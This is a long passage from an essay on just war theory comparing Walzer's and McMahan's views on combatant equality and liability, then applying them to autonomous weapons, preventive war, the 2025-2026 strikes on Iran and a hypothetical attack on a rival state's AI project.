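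The existence of rules in war does not support Walzer's view either, because a rule can limit a wrong without permitting it. Thieves could have a rule against burning down a house to destroy their fingerprints, and burglary would still be wrong. The philosopher Derek Parfit told of real bandits who stopped his mother's boat on a Chinese river in the 1930s. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her keep either her engagement ring or her wedding ring. Similarly, we can praise Rommel for burning the Commando Order without supposing that he had a right to fight for Hitler.

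McMahan also argues that unjust combatants cannot keep the rules of war even if they try. One rule requires the harm an attack does to be proportionate to the good it achieves. Traditional theorists measure that good by the attack's contribution to victory, but the contribution is worth something only if victory is. A Nazi soldier would have no good to weigh against the deaths of the men he would kill, because a Nazi victory would be worth nothing. He could not count saving his comrades' lives as a good, since they could save themselves by surrendering.

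McMahan accepts that if just combatants set out to massacre civilians to force a surrender, enemy soldiers may use force to stop them, provided they cannot prevent the massacre by ending their own war. He calls the significance of this exception negligible because no unjust war could consist mainly of such acts, but it may matter more than he suggests. On Walzer's account, Britain had no justification for bombing German residential districts after mid-1942. The German gun crews who fired at the bombers could not make their government surrender, and their aim of protecting the people below was just. They were also helping Germany's war, and McMahan leaves open whether an act that serves both a just and an unjust aim is permissible. Even if it is, the crews did not have Walzer's equal right to kill, because their permission depended on the wrong the bombers were doing.

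The argument McMahan takes most seriously appeals to institutions. Courts, elections and armies do good only if people perform their roles even when they disagree with a decision. A police officer who enforced only the laws she approved of would undermine the legal system, and soldiers who chose which wars to fight might do the same to national defence. McMahan replies that only just institutions can create such duties, so the argument does not apply to the soldiers of a tyranny. Even in a just state, an official may have to enforce an unjust law, but no role could permit her to execute a prisoner she knows to be innocent, and he thinks killing people who are defending their country is also impermissible. He holds that when an institution malfunctions, the people it serves should bear the harm themselves.

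The comparison with execution fits a soldier who knows his war is unjust better than one who merely doubts that it is just. Many people would say that a prison officer was right to carry out a court's sentence, even if the prisoner later turned out to be innocent. McMahan's better answer to the soldier who trusts his government is that governments have earned less trust than courts. Soldiers who deferred to their leaders have very often fought in unjust wars.

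He also expects refusals to do little harm, because governments find it easy to persuade people that a just war is just. The philosopher Seth Lazar doubts this in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (2010), noting that even the war against Hitler required conscription. He adds that states already undertake too few humanitarian interventions, and that their failure to intervene in Rwanda is the clearest example. Lazar argues that if soldiers fought only when they were nearly certain of their cause, they might have stayed out of Kosovo and Sierra Leone as well.

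### Responsibility and liability

Nobody could fight a just war unless something removed people's right not to be attacked. McMahan thinks people lose this right by being morally responsible for an objectively unjustified threat, not by being dangerous. In his invented case, a villain drugs a sleeping woman and implants a device in her brain that forces her to try to kill you. The villain has since had an accident, lies in bed on a respirator, and cannot call her off. You can save yourself only by shooting her or by taking the battery from the respirator to power a car. McMahan thinks you should take the battery, because the villain is responsible for the threat and the woman, who poses it, is not. He concludes that you may not kill her even if you have no other way to survive, and concedes that this goes against common sense. That conclusion does not follow from the case, because someone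 could prefer to kill the villain and still think it permissible to shoot the woman if he were out of reach.

A person can be responsible in this sense without being to blame. A careful driver whose car goes out of control is responsible for the danger to a pedestrian because she chose an activity she knew carried some risk. Liability determines who should bear a harm that someone has to bear, not who deserves to suffer, so even slight responsibility can be decisive when the other person has none.

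The degree of responsibility still matters, because a defender owes more restraint to people who are less responsible. McMahan argues that in the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition could justifiably inflict as much harm on Iraq's Republican Guard, a highly paid volunteer force, as it needed to stop them. But it may have had to accept greater risks to spare the conscripts, whom the regime had forced into the desert by threatening them and their families.

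On this account, just combatants keep their right not to be attacked unless they wrongfully threaten someone. Nearly all unjust combatants are liable to attack, including those who are asleep or behind the lines, because they are taking part in a continuing attack. Some civilians can be liable too. In 1954, executives of the United Fruit Company persuaded the Eisenhower administration to organize a coup against the democratic government of Guatemala, which had nationalized some of the company's uncultivated land. McMahan thinks the executives were at least as responsible for the killing as the soldiers who carried it out. If attacking the executives would have prevented the coup as effectively as attacking soldiers, it would have been permissible and perhaps preferable.

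McMahan nevertheless opposes almost all attacks on civilians. Voters and taxpayers usually bear so little responsibility that killing them would be disproportionate, though economic sanctions might not be. Killing them would also do little to weaken the war effort. Attackers can seldom tell which civilians are responsible, and responsible civilians live among children and others who are not. These reasons protect civilians in most circumstances, but unlike Walzer's rule, they depend on the facts of each case.

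McMahan would also keep the law neutral between the two sides. He distinguishes the "deep morality" of war from the laws of war, which are conventions for limiting its savagery. Most soldiers believe that their cause is just, so both sides would claim any permission that the law gave to just combatants alone. He also would not punish soldiers merely for fighting in an unjust war. No court could give a whole army fair trials, victors would use the trials for revenge, and soldiers who expected prison would be slower to surrender. Walzer had objected in 1977 that soldiers will not accept a limit just because it is useful. McMahan answers with the ban on poison gas, which armies widely obey although gas on a battlefield is not obviously worse than artillery. He admits that he has no answer if soldiers will obey the conventions only when they mistake them for the deep morality.

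Michael Otsuka (2011), in *Licensed to Kill*, thinks this concession to the law commits McMahan to more than he intends. If the law is right to license unjust combatants to kill, they have a moral right to kill in at least one sense, because others have a duty not to punish them for it. Otsuka believes that even if trials were fair, accurate and useful as a deterrent, most of us would not want to punish ordinary German soldiers of the Second World War who had followed the rules of war. He concludes that the reasons for sparing them cannot be merely practical.

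McMahan (2011), in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, replies that it is wrong to punish people who have broken no law, but that the law is neutral only because it is hard to tell just from unjust combatants. Otsuka's position is closer to McMahan's than it seems, because Otsuka accepts that a German conscript who realised his war was unjust would still have done wrong by supporting it. Walzer did not have in mind a right to kill that leaves the killing wrong.

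### Lazar's dilemma

Lazar finds McMahan's case against moral equality persuasive but objects to his positive account of liability. He thinks it cannot make nearly all unjust combatants liable to be killed while sparing nearly all civilians. Who is liable depends on how much responsibility a person must bear before others may kill him.

If the threshold for liability is high, many soldiers fall below it because they contribute little to the war. S. L. A. Marshall, an American brigadier general, claimed that only 15 to 25 per cent of the Allied soldiers who could have fired their weapons in the Second World War did so, though other writers have disputed the basis for his figure. A large American aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 but only sixty to eighty aircraft. Many soldiers also have good excuses, because governments keep the relevant facts secret and even experts disagree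 about the principles. A pilot or gunner cannot tell the soldiers who are liable from those who are not, so no army could fight without violating people's rights, and the theory would amount to pacifism in practice.

A low threshold makes those soldiers liable, but also voters, taxpayers and perhaps the teacher who taught a gunner mathematics. Lazar imagines a country that can repel an aggressor in a conventional war, losing 20,000 of its own people. It could also win without losses by attacking the aggressor's economic, political and social institutions, which would kill 72,000 adults and 18,000 children. If the adults are liable, their deaths do not count, and the defenders need only weigh the 18,000 children against 20,000 of their own people.

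McMahan replied in a 2011 symposium in the journal *Analysis*. He argues that a soldier who goes armed into a war zone and never shoots anyone has been lucky, because the soldier was ready to kill and might well have had to. The planes on a carrier could not fly without the work of its mechanics. A single civilian's vote or taxes, by contrast, almost never affect whether anyone dies, and people are justified in paying taxes anyway. He compares the soldier to a driver who intends to run you over if he finds you, and the civilians to everyone else on the road.

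Killing civilians also seldom removes a threat. When it works at, all it usually does so by frightening the survivors into surrender. McMahan thinks that using a person's death in this way may require that he be seriously guilty, whereas killing him to stop what he is doing requires only that he be responsible. This answers much of Lazar's example, since the 72,000 adults would not be liable to a campaign of terror and their deaths would count in full.

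The reply is less secure if the attacks work by cutting off the army's money and supplies. McMahan then argues that killing many slightly responsible people can be disproportionate even if each would have been liable on his own. His reason is that dividing the harm between defender and threatener would have been fairer, had that been possible, and the unfairness adds up as deaths increase. He offers this explanation tentatively, and is more confident that numbers matter than about why they do.

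The high threshold gives McMahan more trouble, because he grants that some unjust combatants are not liable. In *Walking the Tightrope of Just War*, Bradley Strawser defends him by pointing out that someone facing a stranger with a knife doesn't know the stranger's history or state of mind either, and may still fight back. That is a fair answer to Lazar's demand for nearly complete knowledge, but a bomber crew has much weaker evidence about a conscript than a person has about a man charging at him with a knife. McMahan adds that a harmless soldier in uniform is responsible for looking dangerous. This corrects *Killing in War*, which had implied that a just combatant who shot such a soldier by mistake would himself become liable to attack.

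McMahan also tries to classify the deaths of such soldiers as side effects. He imagines 100 people in uniform, of whom 99 are unjust combatants and one is a civilian they have forced to dress like them. A helicopter crew shoots all 100, one at a time. He thinks the crew need not violate the ban on intentionally killing the innocent, because the civilian's death does not further their aim. He says the same could be true if the crew shot 99 disguised civilians to be sure of killing one soldier. If the ban allows that, it gives innocent people very little protection, and only a judgment of proportionality could rule out the shooting.

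McMahan's reply gives good reasons for treating most civilians differently from most soldiers, but it does not show that an army can respect the rights of everyone it shoots at. He has to accept that even a just war will kill some soldiers who are not liable to be killed, much as most theorists already accept the deaths of civilians near a military target.

### The traditionalist replies

Walzer answered McMahan in *Philosophia* in 2006, complaining that McMahan describes what responsibility in war would be like if war were a peacetime activity. He also restated the case for excusing soldiers. In a passage that Otsuka quotes, Walzer says that they "were doing the done thing", which their parents, teachers, pastors and leaders had told them was right. McMahan replies in *Killing in War* that terrorists and soldiers who commit war crimes often have excuses just as good, and we still hold them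 responsible.

Gerald Lang (2011) offers a stronger version of the excuse in *Excuses for the Moral Equality of Combatants*. He imagines a man who works for a firm that recovers stolen goods. The man knows that, through error or corruption, the firm sometimes sends its staff on what are really robberies, but he would refuse a job if he knew it was one. He resembles a conscientious soldier more closely than Walzer's bank robber does, and it is hard to say that he has no excuse. But Lang agrees with McMahan that the man has no justification, so the example does not restore an equal right to kill.

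Walzer's complaint about peacetime thinking requires an account of what war changes, and Yitzhak Benbaji offers one. As Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2019) summarise his view in *Just War and Unjust Soldiers*, soldiers on both sides tacitly agree to fight as equals, because otherwise each would have to work out whether his war is just and risk punishment if it is not. If they have agreed, attacking a soldier wrongs him no more than a punch wrongs a boxer in the ring. This would show how rules can create a permission, which Walzer never explains. But a conscript whom invaders surprise in his barracks has hardly agreed to anything, and McMahan denies that people waive their rights merely by defending themselves. Soldiers can also get the benefits of the bargain from laws that treat both sides alike, without giving up any moral right.

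Henry Shue, whom Sagan and Valentino quote, objects that soldiers have "neither the information nor the opportunity for reflection" to judge enemies they often cannot see. He is right about combat, and McMahan largely concedes the point by accepting neutral laws. The objection is weaker when applied to the decision to fight, because a volunteer or a reservist may have weeks to ask whether a war is just, which is the question McMahan most wants soldiers to ask. Lazar adds that soldiers whose society and training have taught them moral equality can hardly be negligent for not asking it. That is a good reason not to blame them, but not a reason for a soldier who has heard McMahan's argument to ignore it.

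### A survey of American opinion

Walzer and McMahan both assume that most people accept moral equality, which Walzer finds reassuring and McMahan disturbing. Sagan and Valentino tested the assumption in 2014 on a representative sample of 750 Americans, with a margin of error of four percentage points. Respondents read invented news stories about a war between two countries, Eastland and Westria. In some versions Eastland attacked without provocation, and in others it was responding to Westria's seizure of Eastland's territory and oil fields. The researchers also varied whether Eastland's soldiers were reluctant conscripts or enthusiastic volunteers, and whether they followed the rules of war or massacred women and children.

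Sagan and Valentino's respondents agreed with McMahan in that they were much more willing to call soldiers unethical when the cause was unjust, even if the soldiers behaved identically. But they were not significantly more lenient towards conscripts, and a majority approved of imprisoning all soldiers who took part in an unjust war, which McMahan opposes. More than a third said that soldiers who executed unarmed women and children had acted ethically if their cause was just. When the killers had a just cause, 43 per cent wanted no punishment for the massacre, compared with 18.5 per cent when they did not. Sagan told Stanford News (2019) that he had expected Americans to be this forgiving only of their own military.

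Sagan and Valentino conclude that writing revisionist principles into the laws of war would encourage the killing of civilians. In *Extremism and Confusion in American Views about the Ethics of War* (2019), McMahan denies that their findings support this conclusion. The findings do fit his own argument for neutral laws, since they suggest that people would readily abuse a special permission for the just side. Walzer suggests in *On Reciprocity and Practical Morality* (2019) that respondents might have favoured equality if the questions had made them think about reciprocity, for example in the treatment of prisoners of war. Another comment, *The Condemnation-Absolution Syndrome* (2019), calls for a replication before anyone draws broad conclusions. The stories in the survey also made clear which side was the aggressor, whereas news reports in a real war often do not.

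No poll can settle whether a soldier in an unjust war may kill. If it could, the same poll would largely excuse massacres. But the results are more awkward for Walzer than for McMahan, because Walzer bases his theory on judgments he believes his readers share, including the judgment that we do not generally blame a soldier who fights for his own government. He can dismiss quick answers to a questionnaire as unreflective, but he would then have to explain which judgments count and why.

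## What the dispute changes for autonomous weapons and preventive strikes

In *Just and Unjust Wars* Walzer wrote that war could not be isolated from moral life until armies fought it with "inanimate objects and not human beings." An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks its own targets once someone has activated it, puts an inanimate object with no life to lose on one side, while the people it attacks can still be killed. Walzer and McMahan disagree about why soldiers may kill one another at all, and the answer partly determines whether people attacked by such a weapon have a complaint that they would not have against a human soldier.

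### Killing by machine

Many objections to autonomous weapons concern their mistakes, such as taking a civilian for a soldier or failing to detect that someone is surrendering. Better engineering could answer them. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins look for an objection that would remain even if the weapons made no such mistakes and reduced deaths on all sides. The objection also must not apply to long-range missiles, which most people accept even though the person who fires one never sees the target.

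Skerker and colleagues' answer starts from a version of moral equality. They argue that people owe it to one another to support just institutions, including foreign ones, and that this sometimes means ceding a right to the officials who run them. A foreign police officer who keeps to the rules, for example, does not wrong a tourist by giving her orders. Similarly, a volunteer soldier cedes his right not to be attacked, but only to enemy soldiers who obey the rules of war and serve a basically just state. Those soldiers cede the same right to him. Skerker and colleagues think this agreement comes with the role, without anyone signing it, because states have no common authority that could decide which of them is fighting justly.

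Only someone capable of having duties can hold a permission of this kind. On their view, that requires understanding what a life is worth to the person living it, which people learn from having projects of their own and knowing that they will die. A machine might obey every rule of war without this understanding. The soldier therefore cannot give up his right to the machine, and the officer who deploys it cannot pass on his own permission. Similarly, an accountant who may read a client's financial records may not send them to another firm. A missile does not raise this problem, because the officer who fires it chooses the target.

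A referee put a dilemma to Skerker and colleagues. If the machine is simple, it is a tool, and the officer kills with it as he would with a gun. If it is sophisticated enough to apply the rules of war, it may be a moral agent, and soldiers could waive their right not to be attacked by it. Skerker and colleagues accept the first half. They reply to the second that a machine could follow the rules better than people do merely by misidentifying fewer objects and reacting faster.

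A machine can be skilful without being a moral agent, but Skerker and colleagues' argument also requires that the officer who deploys it no longer counts as attacking its victims. Simpson and Müller (2015) give a reason to doubt this in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, where they use the example of child soldiers to answer the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who holds that nobody could be responsible for killings by a nearly autonomous machine. The children whom Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed may be too young to be fully responsible for the people they killed, but Kony is responsible for those deaths because he armed the children. An officer who deploys a machine would be responsible for the same reason. Skerker and colleagues can reply that an army wrongs enemy soldiers by sending children against them, whoever is responsible, but most of what is wrong with using child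 soldiers is what it does to the children.

Skerker and colleagues assume moral equality without defending it. They want to explain why so many people find killer robots grotesque, and they think that people who believe in moral equality will feel this whether or not the belief is true. One of the three does not find death by robot worse than death at a terrorist's hands. But if McMahan is right, their argument does not justify the reaction. On his account, just combatants have not given up their right not to be killed, and unjust combatants have lost theirs through what they are responsible for, not by ceding it to particular people. So killing an invader with an autonomous weapon wrongs him no more than shooting him with a rifle would. Killing a defender wrongs him whether the invader uses a machine or does it himself.

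The Yale law professor Paul Kahn also relies on a form of moral equality when he objects to warfare without risk. He holds that soldiers may kill one another only because each is defending himself against the other, so soldiers who face no risk have no right to kill. In *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, McMahan (2012) replies that this principle would forbid most humanitarian interventions, whatever weapons were used. Soldiers who arrive to stop a massacre are under no threat before they intervene, so the killers could deny them the right to fire by ignoring them.

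Walzer seems to say something similar in a 1999 essay on the Kosovo war, where he writes that "You can't kill unless you are prepared to die." McMahan is unsure what Walzer means. The most plausible reading is that soldiers may not protect themselves by shifting the risk onto civilians, as Walzer argued in 1977 about bombing and patrols. On that reading, a pilot who watches a target for hours from a safe place and then fires accurately does nothing Walzer forbids.

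Bradley Strawser goes further in *Moral Predators* (2010), an article on remotely piloted aircraft. He argues that a commander who orders soldiers to pursue a good goal must not expose them to lethal risk that the goal does not require. If an unmanned aircraft can do the job equally well, the commander has a duty to use it. The duty depends on the goal being good, so only the just side has it, and an aggressor's commander should not be looking for a safer way to win. McMahan agrees that riskless weapons are good when just combatants use them, but points out that nobody can prevent others from getting them. Such weapons may make governments more willing both to stop a genocide and to start a war of conquest.

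### Who bears the risk

Simpson and Müller try to judge autonomous weapons without taking a side on who is liable to attack. They treat such a weapon as an engineered system, like a bridge or a drug, that will sometimes fail and kill people it should not. Engineers build a bridge to withstand a certain load or flood, and if a worse flood destroys it, perhaps nobody is to blame. The comparison is difficult to apply to weapons because people who cross a bridge benefit from it, while civilians in an enemy country have not agreed to face armed robots so that the other side's soldiers can avoid danger.

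Simpson and Müller work through the problem with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman. Suppose that 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so we should expect 40 deaths. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. A second reduces the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. That leaves 11 expected deaths, one in the larger group and ten in the smaller, but it makes some people less safe for the sake of others. Simpson and Müller agree that this is objectionable.

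Simpson and Müller deny that autonomous weapons must work in this way. A third policy removes all risk from half the population and halves it for the other half, leaving 10 expected deaths and nobody worse off. If the robots kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would have killed in the same operations, the enemy's civilians also gain, though less than the soldiers who stay at home. Simpson and Müller therefore require that the risk to civilians be both lower than an all-human army would impose and as low as the technology allows. They expect some weapons to meet both conditions, especially in the air, under water and in remote areas, where there are few civilians.

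The test is useful because either camp can adopt it. But it compares a war fought by robots with the same war fought by people, so it leaves out any additional wars a government may start because it risks no soldiers. Each operation could then be safer for civilians even as their total risk rose. The authors acknowledge this worry and offer their conditions only as necessary ones. An aggressor also cannot gain a right to attack by being careful, because the people it invades have a right not to be put at any risk by it.

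The dispute also affects what counts as a malfunction in an autonomous weapon. A machine that attacks only enemy combatants hits legitimate targets on Walzer's view, but on McMahan's view nearly all of those targets are illegitimate if the machine belongs to the aggressor. McMahan notes that no sensor can detect moral liability. He adds that even the distinction between combatants and civilians may be hard to program, because soldiers can discard whatever marks the machine looks for, and in some countries many civilians carry guns.

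His greater concern is that autonomous weapons would leave nobody to refuse to fight. Revisionists hope to persuade soldiers that fighting in an unjust war is wrong, so that governments will find such wars harder to start. Until recently, a war needed the cooperation of many people. Nuclear weapons changed that, but they are so dangerous to their users that few leaders have been tempted to use them. Weapons that select their own targets with some discrimination could let a small group wage an unjust war without convincing anyone else that it was just.

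How much would be lost by replacing soldiers with machines depends on how often soldiers would refuse to fight in unjust wars, and the record gives little reason to expect many refusals. Lazar worries that soldiers with scruples would also hold back from justified interventions, which is a reason to favor machines, since they would remove that obstacle too. A government would still need people to build and maintain the weapons, and they could refuse, but there would be fewer of them and it could choose them for their loyalty. Walzer can share the fear that leaders would lose a practical check, but on his view the soldiers whom the machines replaced would have done no wrong by obeying orders to fight.

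### Preventive war and force short of war

Leaders who can attack without risking their own soldiers will also find it easier to attack early. Walzer rejects preventive war but allows what he calls force short of war. In the 2006 preface in which he condemned the invasion of Iraq, he defended the measures that had contained Saddam Hussein since 1991, including an embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones. American pilots patrolling those zones bombed radar and anti-aircraft sites. Walzer thinks force short of war needs its own rules, more permissive than those for war, because it does not have war's unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences. The distinction is sensible, but a government cannot always keep to it, because whether a single air raid stays short of war depends partly on how the other side responds.

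McMahan (2006), in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, begins more permissively, arguing that all defence is preventive because nobody can defend himself against harm he has already suffered. An attack in progress is strong evidence that more harm is coming, but other evidence could be just as strong. Suppose an illness will paralyse you for a time, starting next week, and an enemy plans to kill you while you are helpless. You have read the plan in his diary, the police don't believe you, and only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill the enemy now if nothing else will save you.

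However good the evidence, the person attacked must also have done something to lose his rights. McMahan imagines a boy of five whose rare combination of genes gives him a more than 99 per cent chance of becoming a serial killer. Confining him for life might be permissible, but it would wrong him, and we would owe him compensation. Soldiers bombed years before a possible war look more like the boy than like the man with the diary. Walzer made much the same complaint about preventive war in 1977. On his account, soldiers lose their immunity by posing a threat, so the targets of a preventive war can never be liable. McMahan asks instead who is responsible for the risk, and finds three ways of becoming liable before an attack.

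1. Someone commits a lesser offence that makes a later attack more likely. McMahan argues that if Iraq had really kept forbidden weapons in 2003, its offence and the danger together might have justified a war that neither justified alone. He suggests a similar defence of Israel's strike in 1967, with the closing of the Straits of Tiran as the offence.
2. Someone takes the first steps in a plan of attack, as the man with the diary does.
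3. Someone firmly intends to attack but has done nothing yet. McMahan thinks that this too can be enough, because forming the intention already puts the victim at greater risk. He admits that the claim is unorthodox.

For the second, McMahan gives a real example, Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. Iraq was still formally at war with Israel, and an official newspaper had said the reactor was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy". Attacking the reactor once it was running would have released radioactive material. Israel struck on a Sunday, when the French engineers were away. McMahan says the raid caused no casualties and treats this as important to his verdict. Other accounts report that ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer died. If those accounts are right, Osirak is a less clear-cut example than he supposed, though perhaps still a defensible one.

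Preventive wars are much harder to justify than this raid, because they seldom kill the people who are planning to attack. Unmobilized soldiers may know nothing about the plan. McMahan denies that they are liable because they would obey an order to attack. Nearly all soldiers would obey, and Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience suggest that most civilians would too. He finds it more plausible that volunteers become liable once their government starts planning an unjust war, because they enlisted knowing they might have to fight. Conscripts would be liable only to a very small degree, and soldiers who will leave the army before the attack would not be liable at all.

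McMahan concludes that a preventive war could be just in principle but will hardly ever be just in practice, so he is close to Walzer on most actual cases. But on McMahan's view, better intelligence about an enemy's distant plans could make a preventive war just, whereas Walzer also requires enemy preparations that make waiting too dangerous.

### The strikes on Iran

On the night of 12 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran. According to Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, its targets included nuclear sites, military commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including the tunnels at Fordo. Reichberg and Syse (2025), in *Preventive war is wrong*, argued within days that both countries had acted without a just cause. They drew on the Jesuit Francisco Suárez and on Grotius, who denied that the mere possibility of an attack gives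 anyone a right to strike first. A commentary in the National Catholic Reporter also found that the American strikes failed the just war test the Catholic Church has historically used.

Their objection is strongest if Iran was only a state that might one day do harm, but defenders of the strikes thought it posed a much greater threat. Years earlier, the political theorist Tamar Meisels (2011) had argued in a talk that, under certain conditions, Israel could justifiably attack Iran in self-defence to prevent it from developing nuclear weapons.

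A larger war followed on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel began a joint campaign against Iran. Wu (2026), in *Commentaries by Katherine P. Wu*, reports that it killed Iran's Supreme Leader and at least 1,443 civilians in its first eight weeks. That spring Kupfer (2026), in *On War*, interviewed Walzer about a blogger's claim that Israel should destroy an enemy bent on destroying it. Walzer agreed that Iran and its allies sought the end of Israel. He still defended the strike of 1967 but called preventive war "much harder to justify", because a distant threat leaves time for deterrence, diplomacy and alliances. He recalled that people had also urged preventive war against the Soviet Union, and was glad that the West had waited. He thought the February attack was unlikely to end the war, but did not say outright whether it was unjust.

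In Gildea's podcast *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?*, the revisionist David Rodin discussed the same war. He noted that President Trump talked about it as a preventive war, and argued that even a very strong belief in a future attack does not justify killing, because the attacker must already have begun something. On his view, you may stop someone today if he has started a machine that will kill you in a year, but you may not kill him merely because he is sure to turn against you later. Rodin and Walzer reach similar conclusions about preventive war, although Rodin starts from the rights of the individuals attacked.

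First Things' *Just War Theory and Epic Fury* is more favourable to the governments that attacked. It holds that just war reasoning gives political leaders the benefit of the doubt because they must weigh many complex factors. McMahan would say that governments have not earned this trust. In 2003, for example, the weapons that were supposed to justify the war in Iraq did not exist. His own account focuses on what Iran had already done or begun to plan, and on which Iranians were responsible for it. The Osirak raid offers little support for a campaign that killed so many civilians.

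### An unfinished AI project

The next such target might be a computing centre. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage a rival's bid to dominate them through AI, with measures ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Suppose a state is considering bombing a rival's unfinished AI project because it fears the completed system would make the rival's armed forces unbeatable. Soldiers guard the site, engineers work there, and families live nearby. The verdicts that follow are inferences from the two theories, not Walzer's or McMahan's own judgments.

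Walzer's principles count against the bombing. A rival's growing power is not in itself enough of a threat to justify an attack, even if waiting would make the danger worse. The danger is also not imminent enough to count as a supreme emergency. Disabling the computers without killing anyone would be easier to defend as force short of war, though the state against which Walzer defended such force had already invaded a neighbour. On McMahan's principles, the bombing might be just if the rival's leaders were planning an unjust attack and the system was part of the plan. The bomber would need good evidence of that plan, and a powerful technology with many peaceful uses is very little evidence of one.

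The theories disagree more sharply when the feared harm is an accident. Suppose the rival means no harm but is recklessly building a system that it may be unable to control. Walzer's test requires an intent to injure, which the rival lacks. McMahan's does not, because he holds that people can be responsible for a danger they never meant to cause, as his careful driver is. People who knowingly imposed a grave risk on the rest of the world could therefore be liable to force that would stop them. It is a separate question whether anyone could show that the risk was high enough to justify killing.

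If the attack goes ahead, Walzer would treat the guards as soldiers. Leaders who ordered an unjust attack would have committed a crime against the guards, but the pilots who carried it out would not be murderers. McMahan would not excuse the pilots so completely. If the rival planned no aggression and imposed no unjust risk, the guards were not liable to any harm, and the pilots wronged them by killing them. If the rival did plan aggression, guards who had volunteered might be liable to some degree, and conscripts hardly at all.

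If the engineers are building a weapon, they resemble Walzer's munitions workers, whom an army may sometimes attack at work but never at home. But an AI system may help to run hospitals as well as armies, so its builders are harder to classify than people who assemble tanks. McMahan gives less weight to where they are. An engineer who knowingly helps to prepare an unjust attack may be more responsible than the guard at the gate and could in principle be liable to attack even at home, while one who reasonably believes that she is working on medical research might not be liable even at work.

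Meisels, in *Assassination* (2014), notes that five scientists connected with Iran's nuclear programme had been killed since 2007. Scientists are legally civilians, she points out, but contemporary just war theories partly extend the status of combatants to civilians who are responsible for unjust threats. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* reports that Israel killed another, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, with a robotic machine gun in 2020. Skerker and colleagues worry that if designers were liable, soldiers could kill an elderly engineer for an aircraft he had worked on thirty years before. McMahan can avoid that result, because killing a retired man would not stop the aircraft. He has more difficulty with an irreplaceable engineer who is still working. He can object that a bomb would also kill her family and that attackers often misjudge who is responsible,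 but those objections weaken as weapons and intelligence improve.

Neither theory allows the attacker to aim at the people living nearby. Walzer would also require the attacker to accept risks to spare them, perhaps by sending saboteurs or by striking when they were away. McMahan would weigh their deaths against an uncertain benefit, since the project might fail anyway or the rival might never misuse it. If the strike had no just aim, he would find no benefit to weigh against their deaths, however carefully the pilots had tried to avoid them.
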